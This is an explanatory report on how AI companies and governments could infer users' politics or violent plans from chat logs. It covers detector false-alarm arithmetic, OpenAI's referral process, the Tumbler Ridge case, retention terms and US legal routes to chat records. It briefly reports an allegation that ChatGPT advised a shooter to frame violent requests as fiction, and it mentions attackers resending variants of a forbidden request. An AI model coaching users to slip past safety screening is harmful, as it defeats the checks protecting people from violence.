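About half of American voters back each major party, so an observer who sorts users by party is looking for something common. People planning a particular act are usually rare, and when they are, even a very good detector searching chat logs will flag mostly people who are not planning it.

### Rare plans and false alarms

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and 10,000 of them (1 in 10,000) plan a certain act, such as joining a banned march. A model reads everyone's chats, finds 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of the other users. GPT-4o did much worse when it guessed parties from Reddit posts. The table compares the hypothetical detector with one that wrongly flags a hundredth as many people, and with the same detector used to find supporters of a party that half the users back.

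| | Rare plan, 1% false flags | Rare plan, 0.01% false flags | Party, 1% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who have the trait | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 million |
| Correctly flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 | 45 million |
| Wrongly flagged | about 1 million | about 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 47% | 99% |

The detector in the first and last columns is the same. Only the base rate has changed, and it takes the share of correct flags from 99% to under 1%. In general:

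share of flags that are right = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + e × (1 − b))

Here r is the recall, b is the base rate and e is the false-flag rate. When the trait is rare, most flags are wrong unless the false-flag rate is lower than the base rate.

Accuracy does not show this when a trait is rare. The first detector labels 99% of users correctly, but its F1 score is about 0.02.

It would also be hard to show that a detector's false-flag rate is 0.01%. In a test on 1,000 harmless users, a detector with that rate would flag nobody about 90% of the time, but one with ten times the rate would also flag nobody more than a third of the time. Researchers would need tens of thousands of harmless chat histories to tell the two apart. They would also need histories from real planners, which are much harder to get.

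A detector can be useful even if most of the people it flags are not planners. In the first column, a flagged user is about 89 times as likely to be a planner as a random user, so the flags greatly narrow the search. Whether that is enough depends on what the observer does with them. A company that spent five minutes reviewing each of the million flags would need 42 people working for a year. A security service willing to question innocent people could skip the review.

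Political organising seems to be rare in real chats. By Zu's figures, 0.3% of political messages concerned protests, petitions and campaigning, which is about 750 messages in 4.30 million conversations. Most of those were presumably about legal activities.

Dissent is hard to infer even where it is common, as it would be if a third of a country's people quietly opposed their government. Nobody has reliable answers to check a model against, because people who hide their opposition from the police have reason to hide it from survey researchers too. The police could train a model on the chats of people they have already arrested, but it would learn to recognise the sort of person they arrest rather than dissenters in general.

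### The same question from different people

A person who asks an assistant how police break up crowds could be a journalist, a novelist, a student writing an essay, or someone planning to fight the police. If all four send the same message, that message alone isn't enough for any model, however capable, to tell them apart.

The rest of the chat history may help show whether a request is for fiction, since a novelist has probably asked about chapters and characters before. But a novelist may also attend marches, and someone planning violence can claim to be writing a novel. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a Mother Jones article about a mass shooting in Canada. That article, which does not describe its sources, alleges that ChatGPT itself advised the shooter to present violent requests as fiction. Accepting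 such a framing will cause a detector to miss some dangerous people, while ignoring it will cause the detector to flag many crime writers.

Ambiguity is less of a problem when inferring party leaning, because many things a person writes carry faint signs of it. An observer can combine these weak clues and rely on the few strong ones. A plan, by contrast, may appear in only one question. The Chicago illustrator's other chats, about invoices and song lyrics, give almost no evidence of whether she is organising the march she asked about, and even less of whether she would go ahead without a permit.

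People also change their plans, so an observer who correctly infers an intention can still be wrong about what the person will do. When police step in early, nobody finds out what the person would have done.

### What models can predict about a person's unstated views

Zaman and Garimella's Indian test concerned a vote people had already cast, and Jain and colleagues asked students to rate a description of their general politics. Neither study tested whether a model can recognise dissent or a plan to protest. Better evidence about unstated opinions comes from a study that gave the model much richer material than a chat log.

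*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took it again two weeks later. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version of the study, read each person's transcript and predicted their survey answers. The table shows how often each method matched people's real answers on 150 questions.

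| Source of the answers | Share that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the group | 59.3% |
| Model given the person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details barely improved accuracy, but the interview raised it by about nine points, so a long conversation reveals opinions beyond those typical of someone's age, race or education. For about one survey question in ten, the interview contained the answer outright, and for about four in ten it gave the model some basis for inferring it.

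Later papers, including *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), often cite a figure from the study's first version: the simulations replicated people's answers 85% as accurately as the people replicated their own. This figure is a ratio, and is easy to misread as the share of correct answers. In the revised results, the same ratio is 87% for the interview-based simulations (69.4 ÷ 79.5) and 75% for always choosing the most common answer, which requires knowing nothing about the person.

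When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words per person, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Many people have typed far more than 1,300 words to an assistant. But the interviewer had asked people about themselves, and users mostly ask assistants for help with other things. An assistant that asked such questions could probably learn a lot about a user in half an hour.

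One of the study's weaker results matters more for dissent and intention. The simulated people's political attitudes followed their general ideology too closely. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among the real participants, compared with 0.57 in simulations built from demographic details and 0.38 in those built from interviews and surveys. The model predicts that a liberal will hold liberal views on nearly everything, so it will tend to miss people who depart from their own side, such as a government supporter who opposes the government's war.

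The other result comes from five economic games that participants played for real money, choosing, for example, how much to share with someone else. Given their interview and survey answers, the model predicted these choices with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the group average for everyone. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was something stable to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when they face incentives. Protesting where it is dangerous risks far more than sharing a few dollars, and the study did not observe whether anyone voted or protested.

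Simulations without interviews can predict groups fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that runs on a laptop and gets the direction of differences between demographic groups right in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a conventional statistical model. On survey questions held back from training, about 4.5% of a group's simulated answers would have to change to match the real ones, compared with 5.6% if every group were assumed to answer like the whole country. A campaign or a ministry might use this to estimate where opposition is likely to be strongest, but it can't identify individual opponents this way.

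People's own ratings of such profiles are weak evidence that the profiles are accurate. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people held 20 short guided chats with a Google model and then filled in a standard personality questionnaire. Scores from the chats and the questionnaire correlated only moderately, at 0.38 to 0.58, yet participants rated both at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. The students who found a model's account of their politics "somewhat accurate" may have been equally uncritical.

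### How OpenAI looks for planned violence

AI companies already search chats for one kind of intention, the intention to hurt someone. OpenAI's most detailed description of its procedure is in its April 2026 post *Our commitment to community safety*.

1. Software scans what users write and do. It includes classifiers, language models that reason about the content, and lists of blocked terms.
2. Trained staff read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
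3. A more thorough investigation scores the overall risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.
4. If the company sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, it notifies the police or another authority.

Each stage discards most of what reaches it, which is a sensible way to handle a low base rate. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software may pick up signs of trouble without fully capturing intent. The company itself decides whether to refer a case to the police, whereas in an emergency request the police ask first. In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, because such conversations are so private.

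Human review seems to be a bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search through millions of messages and cannot keep up.

OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026 but gave no figure for any earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). For a rough comparison, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, Inshorts' short summary of a Wall Street Journal story. At 200 a quarter, the yearly total would be more than 25 times the top of that range. Even so, OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred no more than about one in a million that quarter. A threshold that strict keeps false alarms down but almost certainly misses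 people who go on to commit violence.

The public cases also involve people who stated their plans. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on USA Today's reporting, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Because he had stated his plan, which this report calls a disclosure, the reviewers had to judge whether he meant it but did not have to infer what he was thinking. The public cases give no reason to believe that the system can find someone who keeps a plan to himself.

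Even a detailed statement can mislead. According to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a US man who told ChatGPT about a plan to kill said he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. The man pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges and received eight years' probation.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

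The software had flagged the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", as quoted in Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises another Wall Street Journal report, states that the user had described gun violence scenarios over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Management decided against it, judging that the activity did not show a credible and imminent risk.

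O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. She wrote that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning in what they could see at the time. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. She wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

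OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found the shooter's second account only after the police had released the shooter's name. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, notes that the shooter kept using ChatGPT after the ban.

To judge the decision about the June account fairly, without hindsight, one would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming that month but belonged to people who have hurt nobody. Referring them all seems plainly right if there were five, but if there were 5,000, police would have faced thousands of visits to find one future killer, and a visit eight months before the attack might not have prevented it. O'Leary's letter does not give the number. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to including account bans or a breakdown of referrals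 by country.

### More referrals or fewer

The best argument for more referrals is that a referral is only a lead, which the police can check. In the Florida case, they visited the man's former girlfriend, who had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages. This gave the prosecution evidence from outside the chats, and her account of his jealousy supported the officers' reading of them. A ban gives the police no lead to check, and the company can no longer see what the person writes unless they return under another name.

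Companies also have a growing financial reason to report more users. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over Tumbler Ridge alone. Dozens of grieving families may sue a company that fails to report a killer, but a wrongly reported user may never learn where the tip came from. This difference in legal risk will tend to lower the threshold for reporting, whether or not it should be lower.

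The case for fewer referrals rests first on people like the Brazilian farmer whose arrest OpenAI cited as an example of its referrals working. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. He may have been dangerous, but his lawyer denies that he is guilty and, according to Rijo, argues that investigators received only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

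The officer who read the Florida logs also had only the user's side of the conversation. He found signs of rehearsal and planning, and may well have been right, but an assistant's replies can change what a user's message means. For example, "And then he shoots the guard" reads differently after the assistant has offered three possible endings for a short story. If companies are going to send chats to the police, sending both sides would remove this source of error.

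OpenAI's lawyers argued for users' privacy when staff pressed for more referrals to police, according to the Wall Street Journal. When OpenAI first described the policy in 2025, Futurism also objected that moderators have to judge tone from text, that the company has to work out where a user is, and that someone could make threats in another person's name to send armed police to that person's door. More reporting might also discourage people from describing violent thoughts to an assistant that could have steered them towards help. How often that happens is unknown, because people who hold back leave no messages to count.

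OpenAI lists threats against public officials among the dangers it watches for, but it also recognises that users discuss violence in political and historical contexts. A user who writes that a minister deserves to hang may be making a threat or, much more often, complaining about a policy. An American reviewer may find it hard to tell which when the message is in another language and uses another country's slang. OpenAI has not said which countries received its 200 referrals. In a country whose police also look for critics of the government, a report about one violent sentence would give them a name and a reason to search the person's phone.

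## What chat records are kept, by whom and for how long

An observer can analyse only the chats that somebody has kept. The large AI companies keep an ordinary user's conversations for as little as 72 hours or as long as the account exists, depending on the company, the user's settings, and whether the company's software has flagged a conversation as a possible breach of the company's rules.

### The copies one message leaves

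When the Chicago illustrator asks ChatGPT whether a march of about 200 people needs a permit, her question goes to OpenAI's servers, where the model processes it with the rest of the chat to write an answer. OpenAI keeps the exchange in her account until she deletes it, according to the company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Archiving the chat doesn't change that. The memory feature may also save a separate note about the march.

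Apps built on OpenAI's models send their users' messages to OpenAI through its API, which connects other software to the models. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs can include the messages and the labels that OpenAI's classifiers gave them.

Human reviewers, including outside contractors, also read a subset of conversations with Google's assistant Gemini to rate the answers and enforce the company's rules. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company disconnects these chats from the user's account before contractors see them and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. The text itself can still identify the author. For example, a reviewer who read that a freelance illustrator was planning a march down a named street in Chicago could probably work out who she was.

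If a Claude user allows it, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of their chats for up to five years to train its models, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from models that Anthropic has already trained or is training.

If the illustrator deletes her ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from her account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and anything it must keep for security or legal reasons. A draft leaflet that she saved to ChatGPT's file library would stay there until she deleted it separately. In business accounts, OpenAI's backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 more days.

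### The companies' terms compared

The table shows the terms for personal accounts. Most of xAI's row comes from its FAQ for users of its assistant, Grok (xAI, 2025). xAI's privacy policy contains the same 30-day rule, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Meta told Fortune (2025) that its general privacy policy governs how long it keeps AI chats.

| Company | Date of terms | How long it keeps saved chats | What happens when the user deletes a chat | Training |
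|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Undated | Until the user deletes them | Deletion within 30 days, except de-identified copies and anything needed for security or legal reasons | User can opt out; saved chats stay saved |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Undated | Until the user deletes them | Deletion within 30 days, except flagged chats (up to 2 years), their safety scores (up to 7) and feedback (5) | With permission, de-identified copies for up to 5 years |
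| Google (Gemini) | June 2026 | 18 months; user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Deletion, except chats that reviewers have read (up to 3 years) | If the user turns off saving, no training and deletion after 72 hours, unless the user sends feedback |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Undated | 18 months | User can delete one chat or all of them | User can opt out |
| Meta (Meta AI) | December 2025 | No fixed period | User can delete all chats; Meta may keep data for legal reasons or to prevent harm | Meta uses chats to improve its AI |
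| xAI (Grok) | May 2025 | Until the user deletes them | Deletion within 30 days, except de-identified copies and anything needed for safety, security or legal reasons | User can opt out; feedback may still be used |
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | As long as the account exists | User can delete chat history, with no stated deadline; DeepSeek may keep data on rule violations | DeepSeek uses chats to train and improve its models |

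Opting out of training affects chat storage differently at different companies. When a Gemini user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting, Google stores new chats for 72 hours instead of 18 months. Opting out of training in ChatGPT leaves every saved chat in the user's account. People who opt out to protect their privacy could easily overestimate how much it does.

Users would have to read a lot of small print to find out what chat records are kept, by whom and for how long. Stanford researchers who examined AI developers' privacy policies criticised the long retention periods and the general lack of transparency (Stanford, 2025).

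The terms also change. In 2025 Anthropic gave existing Claude users until October 8 to choose whether it could train on their chats, and introduced the five-year retention period for those who agreed. For these users, the new terms also covered any old conversation they resumed, even if they added only one line.

Flagged chats are the most awkward case for political inference, because Anthropic may keep the text of a flagged conversation for two years but its safety score for seven. Suppose the illustrator asks how police break up crowds and the software wrongly flags her chat. For up to five years after deleting the text, Anthropic could still hold a record that she triggered a safety system, and nobody could check whether the flag was correct.

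### What a time limit prevents

Once a company has deleted every copy of a chat, nobody can get it from that company. Suppose the illustrator asks about the permit on June 1 and a lawyer with a court order requests her conversations on September 1. If she had used Gemini with saving turned off, Google would normally have deleted the exchange by June 4. If she had used a temporary chat in ChatGPT, OpenAI would normally have deleted it by July 1. An ordinary conversation in either product would still exist, and Google would keep the Gemini one until December of the following year.

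A short retention limit probably hides a person's political party better than some other traits. In Zaman and Garimella's study, a few messages often revealed a person's country or gender. Lee and colleagues' best guesses at party depended on a handful of revealing texts scattered through a long history, so a company that keeps only the last month of someone's chats may have none of those texts.

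Deletion also destroys evidence that users themselves may need. Families of people who used ChatGPT before dying by suicide have sued OpenAI, relying on chat logs they had recovered (MacRumors, 2026). Such cases would have far less evidence if the chats left no record.

### Why companies keep chats

Companies keep chats partly because users want their past conversations saved. They also do so to improve their models and to meet legal duties.

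AI companies defend abuse detection most strongly as a reason for keeping chats. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all messages to its most capable models for at least 30 days, including those from business customers whose messages it had not previously stored. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through, and each version may look harmless alone. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored messages. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

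The argument is sound, but political inference also works much better on many messages from one person than on a single message. The stored chats that help a company find a hacker would therefore also help anyone with access to them infer an ordinary user's politics.

### Zero data retention

Business customers can sometimes get zero data retention, under which the AI company doesn't store their messages or the model's replies after answering. OpenAI requires customers to apply for it. xAI, now called SpaceXSI in its technical documentation, lets some customers turn it on themselves, according to SpaceXSI's *Security*. The company advises most of them against it because features that depend on stored data stop working.

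Zero data retention has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may still keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, or keep data because the law requires it. Its newest models are available without storage only if Anthropic expressly authorises it. Anthropic began allowing this after a dispute with customers over its 30-day retention rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, law firms and healthcare providers could not use the models under that rule, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. In September Anthropic promised a system that would keep the monitoring data in storage the customer controls, and offered eligible customers zero retention with Fable 5.1 until that system was ready.

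None of this is available to someone with a personal Claude account. Zero retention applies only to the AI company. If the illustrator uses a small legal-advice app built on such an arrangement, the AI company may store nothing while the app's maker keeps the whole conversation.

When people use an assistant through work, their employer also keeps records of their conversations. OpenAI lets the administrators of its Enterprise accounts decide how long to keep conversations. For Anthropic's business customers, transcripts from tools that run on employees' computers, such as the coding assistant Claude Code, are kept for six years unless the organisation sets another period. If an employee uses a work account to ask about joining a union, the question is stored in a system the employer administers.

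### The New York Times case

A court can override a company's retention period by ordering it to preserve records for a lawsuit, which is called a legal hold. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted.

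The order affected people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not apply to Enterprise and education accounts, or to customers with zero retention, for whom OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. Some users were angry to learn that their deleted chats still existed. VentureBeat quotes a post on X, viewed more than a million times, complaining that a judge could now investigate deleted chats.

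OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. In an update that October, the company wrote that it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. Only a small legal and security team could access the data, and OpenAI was not giving it to the Times or the court at that time. The data probably starts in April because OpenAI usually takes 30 days to erase deleted chats, so chats that users deleted in the second half of April would still have been on its systems in mid-May.

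The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million other conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample of personal users' chats from December 2022 to November 2024, so they date from before the hold. OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected the offer, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. He found that she had properly weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* notes that she had relied on the removal of identifying details and several other safeguards.

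If politics came up as often in those chats as in WildChat, about 660,000 of the 20 million would be political, and roughly 54,000 would contain a view the user stated. The publishers' lawyers are looking for copied articles and have no obvious reason to care about users' politics. But the users were not parties to the lawsuit, and most of their chats probably had nothing to do with newspapers. Zaman and Garimella showed that a model can still infer a lot from chats after identifying details are removed. However, de-identified chats that nobody can link to one another reveal much less than a full history.

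In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the copyright dispute without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

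The publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting chats they needed, but a year earlier users objected that it had kept chats they had deleted. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep more than its privacy policy requires.

### Copies outside the company's control

Users who share a chat lose much of the control that the delete button gives them. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek let users create a web link to a conversation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Google were criticised after Google's search engine indexed chats that people had shared without realising they could become searchable. xAI and DeepSeek both warn users that outsiders may find or copy conversations whose links appear in public.

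Grok users can cancel a share link, but this doesn't delete copies other people have already made. The ShareChat conversations that Zu analysed became public through such links. They were political far more often than those in the other two collections, so shared chats are an unusually good source for anyone trying to infer people's politics.

Other software can also copy chats. The EFF guide recommends checking browser extensions and other add-ons, such as Grammarly, a writing checker that collects and stores much of what people type while using it. If the illustrator drafts a message to an assistant with such an extension running, the extension's maker may get the text before the AI company does, and deleting the chat won't delete that copy. Google warns Gemini users that it doesn't monitor the outside apps they connect to the assistant. Meta shares a user's message with selected partners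 when its own assistant can't answer the question.

Some records about a person come from other people's chats. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) found that Meta's revised privacy policy also covers information that others give its AI about a user. If a friend asks Meta AI for advice on joining the illustrator's march, the illustrator can't delete that conversation and may never know it exists.

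Users generally have to take a company's word that it has deleted their data. In July 2026 a security researcher discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, was uploading customers' entire codebases to the company's cloud storage. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk promised to delete everything, but Axios found it unclear how customers could independently confirm the deletion. These files were code, not chats, but a user who deletes a conversation about a political march also has to rely on the company's word.

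## How governments obtain chat records

Police can often read someone's chats without asking an AI company, because the same conversations are on the person's phone, as TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) points out. The US Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case of this kind. According to police, the suspect gave them a passcode and permission to search the phone, where they found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

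When officers can't open the phone, or don't know whose phone to open, they seek the chat records from the AI company. The table shows the main ways they do this in the United States, where most of the large AI companies are based.

| Route | Who decides | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, usually without a judge's approval | Account details, such as name, email address and payment data |
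| Court order | A judge, on weaker evidence than a warrant needs | Account details and records of use |
| Search warrant | A judge, who must find probable cause | The chats themselves |
| Emergency request | The company | Whatever it thinks necessary to prevent death or serious injury |
| National-security demand | A secret court, or the FBI alone for a "national security letter" | Chats and account details; a letter reaches only limited identity data |
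| Purchase | The seller | Whatever the seller has collected |
| Foreign order | A foreign authority, often with the help of a court in the company's country | Depends on the treaty and the company |

OpenAI (2026) follows this scheme in its rules for governments. American police need at least a subpoena for account details and a warrant for chats. The company tells users before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids telling them or the case is exceptional, such as an emergency. Other companies are vaguer. xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", and Anthropic asks for valid legal process such as a subpoena or warrant. The EFF has said that Anthropic could be more precise.

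Police can also ask a company to preserve records while they apply for a warrant. OpenAI then keeps a copy for 90 days, and for 90 more if the police ask again. If the Chicago illustrator deleted her question about a march permit a day after such a request, OpenAI would still have the copy, and she might not hear about it.

Government agencies have argued that they may buy any data a company may buy, which would avoid the limits a warrant places on what they can demand. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *Re-Drawing the Privacy Line* (2026), a briefing on surveillance law, lists this "data broker loophole" among its subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to sell chats, but the maker of a browser extension that copies what people type into a chatbot could.

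### What the companies report

Governments asked OpenAI for users' chats eight times in the first half of 2024 and 146 times in the first half of 2026. The table gives the number of requests and, in brackets, the number of accounts whose data OpenAI disclosed.

| Period | Account details | Chats | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (49) | 8 (11) | 0 (0) |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (114) | 13 (17) | 1 (1) |
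| July–December 2025 | 224 (307) | 75 (84) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The table has no row for the first half of 2025, so it doesn't show when in that year the rise began. For 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of requests but not the number of accounts.

OpenAI disclosed chats from 17 accounts in the second half of 2024 and from five times as many in the second half of 2025. In the later period, it provided data in response to 83% of government requests for chats, 65% of requests for account details, and only one of the ten emergency requests. It either refused the other requests or had no data to provide.

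Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher on surveillance law, put ChatGPT's users at about 800 million in October 2025 (Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*), so the 84 accounts are about one in 9.5 million. Pfefferkorn expected requests to grow quickly once investigators learned that OpenAI would comply, and the total rose from 309 to 794 in the next half-year.

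Anthropic received two requests for chats in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. It also received seven requests to preserve data and 20 requests for account details, and provided data in seven of those 20 cases. It had received no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not listed a newer report.

Older companies receive far more requests. Microsoft gets over 50,000 law-enforcement demands a year, affecting about 110,000 accounts. Governments made 374,516 requests to Meta in the first half of 2025, according to the chart site Voronoi. Most of these requests concern email, social media and messaging, but they show how many a company can receive once police routinely think of it as a source of evidence.

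### What the counts leave out

OpenAI's figures for government requests cover only some of the ways governments obtain chats. They exclude OpenAI's own referrals to the police and chats that police found on a phone or laptop.

Disclosures about child abuse are much more common. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. OpenAI says these reports can name the user and that the clearing house passes them to the police. Several reports can concern the same user, so the number of people reported is smaller.

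OpenAI and Anthropic report the number of national-security demands they receive only as a range. OpenAI reported "0-249" for both the first half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, so the true figure could have risen from 0 to 249 without any visible change. Anthropic reports a range of 0 to 99, a year late.

A company's count of government demands doesn't include requests from lawyers in private lawsuits, which go through a separate process, according to OpenAI (2026). It also leaves out purchases from data sellers and demands sent to the maker of a small app that runs on OpenAI's models.

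The reports also don't break the requests down by country or crime, so a reader can't tell whether the 146 requests for chats in early 2026 concerned fraud, murder or a demonstration. A single request may cover one person or thousands, which is why the EFF wants companies to count bulk demands separately.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police normally need a warrant to conduct a search, and the judge who issues it must find probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must specify what they may search. These rules apply only if obtaining the records counts as a search, which generally means that it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

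For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in information they hand to someone else. It applied this "third-party doctrine" to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave almost everything a person does online unprotected, including chats with an AI assistant. In 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Court refused to extend it to a week of phone-location records.

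The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its users' location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google eventually named three people, including Okello Chatrie.

The justices held, by six votes to three, that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion rejected the argument that he had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google. A phone user does not really share information, she wrote, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She also noted that two hours of records would let officers find out who had attended a political rally.

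The *Chatrie* opinion doesn't mention chatbots, and lawyers disagree about how broadly it applies. Kagan compared the location records to emails, documents and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chat history fits that description well. But the ruling rests partly on how much a person's movements reveal, and on how phones record them in the background. A prosecutor can argue that someone who types a question to ChatGPT has deliberately sent it to a company.

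An older case, *United States v. Warshak* (2010), may be a better precedent for chats. In that case, a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to read emails stored by a provider. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that a prompt is exactly the kind of content that *Warshak* protected, and that *Chatrie* weakens the claim that users give up their privacy by using the service. The prosecutor's reply that chat users send their words deliberately would apply equally to email, which *Warshak* protects. *Warshak* does not bind courts in Illinois, where the illustrator lives, but large technology companies have followed it nationwide. A court that takes up the question will probably require a warrant for chats.

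### The Stored Communications Act

American police usually rely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986 as well as the Constitution. The Act limits when companies may disclose their customers' communications and sets out which legal process the government needs for each kind of data. Congress wrote it partly because it feared that the Constitution might not protect data held on somebody else's computer.

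The Act covers services that let users send or receive communications, and services that store or process data for the public. It is debatable whether a chatbot fits either category. A message to ChatGPT has no human recipient, and the company that carries the message also generates the reply.

Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act does apply. Courts have accepted for more than 20 years that data passing between a person's browser and a website is an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of a communication. Two other specialists, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, reach the same conclusion from the Act's legislative history.

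The US government seems to agree, since it cited the Act in a 2025 application for a ChatGPT user's data. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an old template. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, reports that the panelists also thought the Act probably covers chatbots, but conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

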